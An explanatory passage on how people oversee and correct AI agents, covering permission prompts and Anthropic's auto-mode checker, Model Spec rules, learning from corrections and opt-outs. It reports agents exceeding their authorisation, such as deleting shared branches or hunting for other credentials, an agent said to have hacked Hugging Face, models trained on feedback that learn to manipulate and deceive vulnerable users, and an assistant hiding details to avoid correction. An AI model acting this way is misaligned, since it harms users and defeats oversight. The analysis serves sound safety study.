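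A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approval isn't the only reason interruptions rose. If experience raised the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% and changed nothing else, the interruption rate could rise from 5% to 9% only with a very large gap between the two kinds of session. Users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. Other possible reasons Anthropic mentions are that experienced users give the agent harder tasks and know better when to intervene.

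Claude Code also stops itself to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became harder, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did, and it stopped to ask more often than users stopped it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

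| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
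| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of the assistant's stops was a request for approval. In most of the others, the assistant needed information or a choice from the user. A tired user can't provide these just by clicking "yes", although she could still pick the first option on a list. Many of the users' interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Some users interrupted because they were impatient, and others because they already had what they needed.

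### What the usage data leave open

These figures can't show whether the oversight was effective. A session may go uninterrupted because nothing went wrong or because nobody was watching. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching every serious mistake, or could be stopping harmless work while serious mistakes go through. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful and how many of those users stopped. They could test this directly by mixing known bad actions into the prompts and counting the refusals.

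Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask them at the wrong moments. Claude did the classifying as well, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls made through the developer interface for the simplest tasks, and 67% for highly complex ones. Where the researchers could check its judgements, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so they treat these percentages as upper bounds.

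Anthropic's internal results are somewhat more reassuring. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled by Claude's own assessment, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users are programmers, who can test code before they use it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

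Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data are consistent with this advice but don't prove it, because they don't compare how many harmful actions get past each style of supervision. The company also sells an agent that people find more convenient with fewer prompts.

### Letting a second model approve

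Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so about 13 prompts in 14 made no difference to what the agent did. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are tired or inattentive, because a user who read every prompt would also accept 93% if 93% of the actions were fine.

Auto mode, Anthropic's design for reducing these prompts, uses software to handle most approvals. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review them afterwards with version control, which records every change. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks almost everything else before it happens, including shell commands and messages to outside services. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged.

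The checker is strict about consent. If the agent chooses a step on its own, the step counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic adapted several examples from its internal log of incidents:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies on a shared server as well.
- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
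- An agent that hit a login error began searching for other credentials it could use.

The checker would block all three. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user hears about blocks only after three in a row or 20 in one session. This keeps false alarms from causing a new kind of fatigue. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary sessions, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones out of 10,000, so about five alarms in six would be false. A user who had to deal with them all might soon start approving actions without checking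 them.

The errors in the other direction are more serious. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

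In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. The Friday assistant makes much the same mistake when it takes one approval to cover every later Friday.

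Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems. The 93% figure doesn't show where users who approve by habit fall between these two groups.

Many users had already bypassed the prompts by setting standing rules that let the agent run, for instance, any Python code, which allows it to do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the checker.

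### Plans, limits, undo and interruption

A user could instead approve the whole plan once, at the start. She is more likely to read one prompt than forty, but she has to decide when there is the least information about what the assistant will find. Some problems in the *AGENTABSTAIN* tests emerged only partway through a task, so an approval at the start could not have covered them. A short plan can also make the most important step easy to miss. "Decline Friday's meetings" sounds harmless unless she remembers that one of them is a client call, so the plan should name any step that she can't undo.

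Limits agreed in advance let a user think carefully once and leave the checking to software. An agent with a budget of $4,000 can't waste more than that, even if she never looks at another prompt. This works well for money and time, which are easy to count. A client's goodwill is harder to measure, but the user could protect it with a rule, such as one that forbids the agent from cancelling meetings with anyone outside the company.

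A user who can undo an action may not need to decide on it beforehand. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through its developer interface are irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. In principle, a product could ask about only those and let her reverse the rest. But the rare irreversible actions may account for much of the harm, and undo helps only if she notices the mistake in time. If the assistant cancels a client call, she can put it back on her calendar later, but the client may have filled the slot by then.

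The option to interrupt at any time doesn't require the user to watch the assistant, but it only protects her while she is watching. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest one in a thousand had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, and few people will watch for that long. Some harm also happens too fast for the user to interrupt. The assistant could send eight cancellations before she found the stop button, although a ten-minute delay on outgoing messages would give her a chance to stop them.

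A product can combine these methods so that the user sees few prompts and has good reason to read them. For example, the Friday assistant declines the routine meetings and asks only about the client call.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The assistant should take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

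OpenAI doesn't want its agents to ask about everything. Its *our approach to the model spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The agent therefore has to judge which details are safe to fill in.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the spec's rules as based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Several of the new examples concern agreed scope, meaning what the user has authorised an agent to do and within what limits. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), an agent that books a business trip to London should first propose a definite scope, with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within those limits even if exceeding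 them would benefit the user.

In another example, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices without asking, as long as each is under $5,000. If the supplier's bank details change, the agent must still stop and ask, because fraudsters often pose as suppliers and request payment to a new account. The user's advance approval covered only routine payments, which don't include payments to a new account.

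Vague permission doesn't remove the limits on what an agent may do. Suppose a user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives the fee only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

OpenAI has changed its Model Spec's rules on side effects, which are the consequences of an agent's actions beyond the task itself. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the rule about controlling and communicating side effects has moved from root level, where nobody outside OpenAI can override it, to user level, where users can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though he reports that it makes no practical difference according to the AI model Claude Opus. Under a new root-level rule, models must treat side effects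 as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the update followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

Anthropic has a written constitution for Claude. In the comparison by thezvi, Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue more than OpenAI, which relies more on principles and rules of action. Anthropic says in its usage study that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

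Written rules describe what a developer is aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow its own. The examples may also be too easy. thezvi complains that many of the new ones have answers that several considerations already support, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The invoice example fits his description, since changed bank details are a well-known warning sign. A harder case would be a $4,900 bill, with the same bank details as before, from a supplier that usually charges $900. The bill is under the user's limit, but she may not have had such a bill in mind when she set it.

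Another of OpenAI's examples avoids a prompt. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously told the model that she cares about predictable hours. The model can use that preference without asking her again if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. She can ignore the assumption if it is right. If her priorities have changed, she still has to notice the assumption to correct it, but a mistake at this stage affects only a comparison on her screen.

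## What a correction tells the assistant

On Friday, the assistant's proposal to decline all eight meetings is worth 7 if the user can only approve or veto it. If she can also correct it, by restoring the client call and letting the other seven cancellations go ahead, the bad case is worth +8 instead of 0, and the proposal is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4

This is as much as the assistant could get by asking about the call beforehand. The extra 2.4 depends on her spotting the problem and being able to fix it without effort. In the bad case she gains 8 by editing the plan instead of vetoing it, so a one-minute edit is probably worthwhile, but one that takes half the morning may not be.

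A correction can also narrow down the user's wishes much faster than a veto can. There are 256 ways to keep or drop eight meetings. If the assistant thought them all equally likely and the user never made mistakes, a veto would rule out one schedule and leave 255, while a correction would leave only the schedule she chose.

### A choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for learning from feedback, which treats a veto or a correction as a choice. The assistant has to know which options the user had and what each would have led to. It can then work out how likely her choice c would be under each candidate reward r:

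P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the outcome that c leads to, and the sum covers all her options c′. As in inverse reward design, a larger β means a more reliable user. The assistant then updates its belief using Bayes' rule.

If the user is perfectly reliable, a veto shows only that she likes stopping at least as much as the plan, while a correction shows that she likes the corrected plan at least as much as any other correction she could have made.

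When the user is less reliable, the result depends heavily on what else she could have done. The table uses the Friday values, β = 0.5, and a starting probability of 0.7 that the assistant assigns to her wanting a free day.

| Her options | Her choice | How likely if she wants a free day | How likely if she meant routine meetings only | Probability of a free day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
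| Approve or veto | Veto | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Approve, veto or restore the call | Restore the call | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Approve, veto or restore the call | Veto | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Restoring the call is weaker evidence that the user doesn't want a free day than a veto from a user who couldn't edit the plan. Someone who does want a free day loses only 4 by keeping the call but 10 by vetoing the whole plan, so she is more likely to restore the call by mistake than to veto the plan by mistake.

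The assistant learns more about the other seven meetings from the correction than it would from a veto. Suppose it also considers the possibility that she typed "Friday" by mistake and wants to keep everything, in which case declining seven meetings is worth −10 to her and declining eight −20. If she can only approve or veto, she would almost certainly veto whether she made this mistake or meant the routine meetings, so the assistant couldn't tell from a veto which is true. If she can also make corrections, she would be about 150 times as likely to restore only the client call if she meant the routine meetings as if she typed "Friday" by mistake.

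If she vetoes when she could have restored the call instead, the assistant should suspect that it has misunderstood the request altogether. The probability of a veto is below 2% under both of the original readings, but 99% under the mistaken-Friday reading.

Jeon and colleagues tested this kind of inference with a simulated human who could either correct a robot's path or turn the robot off. On one map, every correction led through lava, so the human's best choice was to turn the robot off. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. On another map, a correction was best, and the robot learned from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. Considering the unused options led to lower regret in new environments, especially when the human chose carefully. But the robot's expected regret was high if the human chose at random and the robot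 assumed the choice was deliberate.

A calendar assistant could make the same mistake if its edit button were hidden in a menu. A user who never found the button can only veto, and her veto should lower the probability of a free day to 0.02. If the assistant wrongly assumed she had chosen not to edit, it would leave the probability at 0.43.

Treating her correction as the best possible edit carries a similar risk. She may have restored the client call because she noticed it first, then run out of time before restoring the team lunch. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more modest inference, that the edited plan is only better than the original. This seems safer for hurried edits.

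The same formula can help the assistant decide which kind of feedback to request. In simulations on grid maps, full demonstrations of a task were most useful at first, when the robot knew little about the reward. Comparisons between two paths became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

### Pushing a robot arm

People can correct a robot arm by pushing it. Suppose the arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table, and the user pushes it down. Under impedance control, a standard method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

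In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, built a robot that treats the push as evidence of what she wants. It goes through four steps, over and over, while she pushes:

1. It bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and assumes that she wants the bent path.
2. It measures the features of both paths, such as their height above the table.
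3. It changes the weight of each feature in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

If ξ is the planned path and ξᴴ the bent one, the third step is

new w = old w + α( φ(ξᴴ) − φ(ξ) )

where w are the weights, φ the features and α the size of the step. For example, if the height feature is 0.8 on the planned path and 0.6 on the bent one, and α is 0.5, the weight on height falls by 0.1. The robot now prefers lower paths, so it keeps the mug low after she lets go.

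The rule comes from a noisily rational model of the user. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the log-probability of the bent path as w · (φ(ξᴴ) − φ(ξ)), minus a penalty for the effort of pushing. They add a prior that keeps w close to the robot's initial weights, then solve for the most probable w. The effort penalty doesn't depend on w, so it drops out, which leaves the update above.

To react in real time, the robot keeps a single best estimate of the reward weights instead of a probability distribution over them, and it plans as though it were about to learn the true weights. It therefore learns when a person pushes it but never acts to prompt a push, so it lacks the incentive to check in that reward uncertainty was supposed to provide.

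Ten people from the Berkeley campus, all with technical backgrounds, tried the robot on three tasks: holding a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. With the learning robot, they pushed with less total force and for less time, and the robot did the tasks better. All three differences were significant.

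On scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and gave impedance control 1.7. The scores for how little effort each took were 5.1 and 1.25. But participants found the learning robot no more predictable than impedance control, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode".

A robot that learns should beat one that can't, so the size of the difference is weak evidence of how good this method is. The researchers also chose the objectives and showed participants the desired path before each task. The study therefore tests whether a robot that already has the relevant features can learn a clear preference from pushes, not whether people know what they want.

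### Accidental changes

A push often changes more than the person intended. Someone who pushes the arm towards the table may tilt the cup as well, and the update above would teach the robot that she wants it tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer article on the same approach, tests changing only the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

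Twelve participants compared updating one weight at a time with updating every weight at once. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong at the start, the robot ended up with a better estimate of the reward by updating one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, this method made the robot better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the right height. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with this method, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But their corrections didn't take significantly less time or force.

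A calendar edit can also include a change the user didn't intend. If she drags the client call back to Friday and drops it half an hour later than before, an assistant that learns from every change might conclude that she prefers later calls. But if she meant both changes, an assistant that learns from only one will need another correction.

### When the robot lacks the feature

Sometimes the correction concerns something the robot can't represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns to stay near the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over the feature weights wouldn't prevent this, because every candidate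 reward lacks a feature for distance from people.

The robot can notice, however, that her push was a strange way to lower the arm. Bobu and colleagues have it work out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then estimates how well the known features explain her push:

β̂ = k / ( 2( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

Here u is her push, u* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of directions she could push in, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose ‖u‖² is 10. If she pushed almost straight down and ‖u*‖² is 9.5, the estimate is 7. If she pushed mostly sideways and ‖u*‖² is 1, the estimate is about 0.4.

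To interpret these estimates, they asked 12 people to correct a particular feature and recorded the pushes. They then calculated β̂ both with and without that feature in the robot's model. The estimates were significantly higher when the feature was included, and close to 0 when it wasn't. The robot uses this pattern to estimate how likely a new push is to be about a feature it can represent, and it changes its weights less when that seems unlikely.

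In a second study, 12 participants corrected the robot in person. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this method led to significantly lower regret than learning fully from every push. When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly, so the extra caution seemed to do no harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning.

This works from a single correction, so it helps sooner than the test by Milli and colleagues, in which a robot watched ten orders before deciding whether its model fitted. But it can miss errors. If the person pushes the arm straight down to keep it away from a lamp, the robot will treat the push as a perfectly efficient way to lower the arm and will confidently but wrongly conclude that the person wanted it lower.

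Even when the method works, the robot still can't identify what the person wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) stresses this limit in a later version of the approach. An assistant that can talk can also treat low confidence as a reason to check in. If the user keeps moving meetings in a way that none of its candidates explains, it could ask her what she is trying to do.

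### Treating a move as a signal

In the block-building game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the user places one block and then the robot places the last one. Sometimes no move by the user will correct the robot in time. In one such case, she wants both blocks at the side, while the other possible shape has one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1.

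If she puts her block at the side, a robot that interprets her actions literally, as if she were building alone, raises its belief in her shape only from b to

2b / (1 + b)

The robot puts its own block at the side only if this exceeds ½, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is below 1/3, the robot puts its block on top when she starts at the side, and at the side when she starts on top, so the pair scores 0 instead of 2 either way.

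Something similar could happen on Friday if the assistant watches the user decline meetings herself. If she wants to decline only the routine meetings, she could start with any of seven. If she wants a free day, she could start with any of eight. Seeing her decline a routine meeting first therefore multiplies the odds that she means only the routine ones by just 8/7. With the Friday values, the assistant should cancel the client call if the probability it gives to her meaning only the routine ones is below 1/8. So if that probability starts below 1/9, the assistant will still cancel the call after seeing her decline a routine meeting first.

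To remove the limit, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot imagine a user who knows how a literal robot would respond. Suppose b is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot usually, but not always, picks the block that looks better to it. (The percentages here use a noise level from the paper's own plots.) If the user starts at the side, the literal robot gives her shape a probability of 1/3 and puts its own block at the side about 34% of the time. If she starts on top, it puts its block at the side about 88% of the time. Her expected scores are then:

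| What she wants | She starts at the side | She starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks at the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| One at the side and one on top | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A user who wants the other shape does better by starting on top, so the real robot can treat a block at the side as a signal that she wants both blocks there.

This is hard for the user, because she has to know how the robot reasons and pick her move accordingly. If users who want the other shape start at the side by mistake 10% of the time, her block at the side raises the robot's belief that she wants her shape from 0.2 to about 0.71, which is enough for the robot to build it. If they do so 29% of the time, and she is about as careful as they are, the belief reaches only about 0.42 and the robot builds the wrong shape.

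Suppose 20% of users want both blocks at the side, and a share s of all users know the code while the rest build as if they were alone. A robot that treats every first move as a signal then scores 1.2 + 0.8s on average and a literal robot scores 1.6, so the signalling robot does better on average only if more than half the users know the code. But the literal robot fails everyone in the 20% whatever they do, while anyone who learns the code can get the shape she wants from the signalling robot.

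Lazarski and Fisac calculated their results and didn't test the method on people. Their theorem also requires that every goal has its own signal. One move can't meet this condition on Friday if all 256 schedules are possible, because there are only eight meetings she could decline first.

For most software, an edit button is a simpler solution. In the block game, the user can't remove a block and gets no turn after the robot's. On her calendar, she can restore the client call unless the assistant has already told the client.

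### This call, client calls or always

After a correction, the assistant must still decide how widely to apply it. When the user restores the client call, she might want to keep this call, any call with this client, or every client call from now on. Losey and colleagues' robot generalises within a task, so if someone pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks.

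The assistant may not even know which action the user is correcting. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that human feedback always arrives after the action it concerns, and that it can refer to one moment or to a whole sequence. If the assistant has declined three meetings when the user types "no", she could mean any or all of them. Her correction is much clearer if she restores a particular meeting.

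The assistant can treat the scope of a correction as uncertain. Suppose that a week after restoring the call, she types "clear my Friday" again, and there is another client call on the calendar. The assistant thinks it equally likely that she always keeps client calls and that last week's call was special. If she always keeps them, she doesn't want a free day. If last week's was special, the usual probability of 0.7 that she wants one applies. The overall probability that she wants a free day is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

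Keeping the call is now the better default, but if she wants a free day, it is worth 4 less than declining everything. Asking therefore gains 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 on average, which is more than the 1 lost by interrupting her, so the assistant asks. If she says to keep this call too, the probability that she always keeps client calls rises to about 0.77, and the probability that she wants a free day the following week falls to 0.16. Another question would gain only about 0.65, so from then on the assistant keeps client calls without asking.

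The assistant should be much slower to generalise a correction in the opposite direction. Suppose it proposes to keep the call and she tells it to cancel that one too. If it then wrongly cancels a later call, she loses 28, the difference between +8 and −20. If it wrongly keeps a later call, she loses only 4. So a correction that restrains the assistant can reasonably cover similar cases, while one that gives it more freedom should usually apply only to the case at hand.

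If the assistant holds back too broadly, that can still be a nuisance, and she might not notice, because a call that stays on the calendar looks like any other call. The assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking when she makes the edit, "Keep client calls every week, or just this one?" She is already thinking about the calls, so the question interrupts her less than it would a week later.

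### An assistant that avoids corrections

If an assistant learns well, its user should need to correct it less often. But rewarding the assistant directly for receiving fewer corrections is risky, because it could also reduce them by influencing the user.

If the user reads the proposal for Friday and corrects anything she dislikes, she will edit "decline all eight" 30% of the time and "decline seven and keep the call" 70% of the time. An assistant that only minimised corrections would propose declining all eight, even though that does far more harm if she approves without reading. It could reduce corrections further by writing "decline Friday's meetings" without mentioning the client call, so that she doesn't realise there is anything to correct.

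An assistant that also cares about her reward has less reason to hide the call. Suppose its objective is her reward minus a penalty of c for each correction. Naming the call is then worth 9.4 − 0.3c, and leaving it out is worth 1 if she never notices. The assistant hides the call only if c is more than 28, the difference in her reward between keeping a call she wants and losing it. But an assistant that underestimates how much she values the call would hide it at a much smaller penalty.

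Losey and colleagues include a term of this kind in their robot arm's reward function. They subtract a penalty for the human's effort, because people want the robot to do the task without their help. Their robot only learns from each push and plans a better path, so it has little opportunity to lower the penalty in unwanted ways. A more capable planner with the same reward might also carry the cup where the person can't reach it.

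An assistant trained directly on users' reactions doesn't have this protection, because its only objective is to get good reactions. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in practical settings. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

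Such selective behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. If a developer inspects 100 random conversations and 2% of users are vulnerable, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes none of them. With 50 conversations the chance is 36%. Average ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, since manipulated users rate the model well.

The users were simulated, so these results don't show how many real people are vulnerable or how badly a deployed assistant would treat them. The results also concern ratings, such as a thumbs-up, rather than corrections. But a developer who trained a model to receive fewer corrections would create the same incentive to manipulate the user.

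Williams and Carroll discuss two remedies that may seem promising: continuing safety training, and using other language models as judges to filter out problematic responses during training. A filter removes only the manipulation that the judge recognises, so training would still reward manipulation too subtle for the judge to catch. It may be safer to leave the number of corrections out of the training objective and use it only to monitor the assistant, alongside an independent measure of the quality of the work.

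### When the user's preferences change

An assistant could also avoid corrections by changing what the user wants. The standard assistance game can't represent this. Suppose the user wants to keep the client call, so the best plan is worth +8. Over several weeks, the assistant persuades her that client calls are a waste of time, and she now values a completely free Friday at +10. Declining everything is then 2 better than the original plan by her new preferences, but it is worth −20 by her old ones.

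An assistant that scores its plans by what the user will want afterwards has a reason to persuade her to want the result. Scoring them by what she wanted before they met would remove that reason, but the assistant would then also ignore her when she changed her mind for reasons of her own. A more sensible rule might accept only the changes that the assistant didn't cause, if there were a reliable way to identify them.

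Some influence on the user's corrections is helpful, so a ban on all of it would go too far. Losey and colleagues mention research in which a robot advises people on how to teach it, so that they give better corrections. Users of the block-building robot would likewise need to learn its code. Explaining to a user how to correct the assistant makes her feedback more informative, but persuading her that she doesn't need to correct it makes her feedback less informative.

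A developer could look for unwanted influence by occasionally showing the user a plan like one she rejected in her first week. If she now approves it, she may have learned something, her job may have changed, or the assistant may have worn her down. The assistant shouldn't infer the reason from her approval alone. It could show her the earlier rejection and ask what has changed.

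## Opting out of the assistant's policy

A user who is tired of correcting her assistant can opt out of letting it make a whole kind of decision. A veto stops a single plan, such as one for this Friday, but an opt-out also covers plans the assistant hasn't made yet, so she has to judge its policy as a whole.

Suppose the assistant never asks, and cancels all eight meetings whenever she types "clear my Friday". It thinks she means only the routine meetings 30% of the time, so it values this policy at +1 a week. In fact she means only the routine meetings 40% of the time, and the policy is worth

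0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

She would do better with the baseline, which is worth 0. But the assistant estimates that opting out would lose her 1 a week. Doing nothing is always one of the assistant's options, so an assistant that maximises her expected reward never picks a policy it expects to be worse than doing nothing. So opting out can only benefit her if the assistant is wrong about her, if it partly serves someone else, or if she values something its reward leaves out, such as running her own diary.

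She could instead keep the assistant and watch for bad plans. If she catches and vetoes a bad plan in time with probability r, the policy is worth 8r − 2, not counting the attention this takes. Opting out is better if she would catch fewer than one bad plan in four.

### Scope, duration and replacement

The gain from an opt-out depends heavily on how much the user has to give up. Suppose the assistant also sorts her mail, a service worth 3 a week.

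| What she refuses | What the assistant still does | Value of an average week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cancels all eight meetings and sorts her mail | 1 |
| Decisions about client calls | Declines the seven routine meetings and sorts her mail | 9.8 |
| All calendar decisions | Sorts her mail | 3 |
| The whole assistant | Nothing | 0 |

If the product offers only the last of these opt-outs, she will keep the assistant, because 1 is more than 0. She will go on losing 2 a week from its calendar policy, and the developer may take her staying as a sign that she likes it.

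She can also refuse personalisation and keep the service. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, describes how visitors to a website can turn off personalised ads from Google's network on that site and see non-personalised ones instead. A calendar assistant without personalisation might treat her like an average user.

An assistant that no longer acts on a user's calendar could still watch how she manages it. Watching might help it improve if she opted out because its plans were bad, but if she opted out for privacy, the assistant would be doing what she wanted to prevent. The settings should therefore let her refuse the assistant's actions and its observation separately.

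Her opt-out lasts until she changes her mind. If the assistant later learns to keep client calls, she misses out on 6.8 a week by staying opted out. But if the opt-out expired without her noticing and the assistant had learned nothing, she would be back at −2. A reminder every 13 weeks would avoid both problems. If each interruption sets her back 1, the reminders set her back less than 0.1 a week. If she ignores a reminder, the opt-out should stay in place.

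### Three hard cases

A company can make the baseline worse on purpose. Suppose it changes the calendar so that, with the assistant off, the software accepts every invitation, and her average week falls to −3. The assistant's policy, still at −2, now beats the baseline. As in cautious planning, moving the reference point has changed the choice. A fairer baseline is what she had before the assistant arrived, or what people who never installed it have now. Neither is perfect, since a company may have good reasons to drop an old tool that few people use. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same change if the change didn't affect how many people opted out.

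An opt-out can also burden other people. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) gives the example of smart meters that let an electricity company turn down customers' air conditioning when demand peaks. A household that leaves the programme gets a cooler home, but the others may have to cut back more. Leaving still counts as an opt-out, because the household returns to what it had before. But how freely a household should be able to leave depends on what households owe one another, and the company can't settle that by predicting more accurately what this household wants.

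The third case is a user who opts out only to escape questions. Suppose the assistant asks ten questions a week, each of which lowers her total by 1, and then always picks the better plan. Its plans are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, but the questions bring her total down to −0.8. Her opt-out should take effect, although she would have been happier with a quieter assistant. A separate "stop asking" button would help if it made the assistant keep the client call whenever it was unsure, a policy worth 6.8. The button would do harm if the assistant treated it as permission to act on its best guess and cancelled everything.

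### What an opt-out reveals

When a user opts out, the assistant can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but it learns little about what. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Her situation | Probability beforehand | Chance that she opts out | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is content | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| The plans are bad | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| There are too many questions | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
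| She wants to run her own diary | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When she opts out, the probability that she is unhappy with the arrangement rises from 10% to 77%. But the odds among the three possible reasons stay at 4 to 3 to 3, because each makes an opt-out equally likely. The assistant could ask her why she is leaving, as long as she can leave without answering.

After that, she sends no more data, which can make a bad policy look good. Imagine 1,000 users. Cancelling everything is worth +10 to 600 of them and −20 to the other 400, so the average is −2. If 300 of the unhappy users leave, the average among those who remain is

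(600 × 10 − 100 × 20) / 700 ≈ +5.7

The policy hasn't changed, and it is still worth −2 on average to new users. A developer who trains the assistant only on the remaining users will conclude that the bad case has a probability of 14% instead of 40%. Rewarding the assistant for the remaining users' average satisfaction gives it a reason to drive unhappy users away.

### When the platform can lose a user for good

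Johari and Schmit study how a platform should act when a user will leave if pushed too far. At each step, the platform picks a level x, such as how many emails to send her. It earns r(x), which normally rises with x, unless x exceeds her hidden threshold θ, in which case she leaves for good. The platform knows only the distribution of thresholds, F.

It might seem best to start low and raise x for as long as she stays. Johari and Schmit prove that if her threshold never changes, the platform should instead choose one level and keep to it. The best level maximises

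r(x) · (1 − F(x))

which is the reward multiplied by the share of users who stay. If r(x) = x and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best level is 0.5, and half the users leave at the first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the platform earns 2.5 per user on average. If it started at 0.3 and moved to 0.5 at the second step, it would earn 2.46. The gentler start shows which users tolerate 0.3, but the platform was going to try 0.5 anyway, so the information has no value.

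A more patient platform would choose the same level. But patience matters if a user's threshold varies at random from step to step, for example with her mood, because then she might leave at any step. In that case, with the same numbers, the best level falls to about 0.24.

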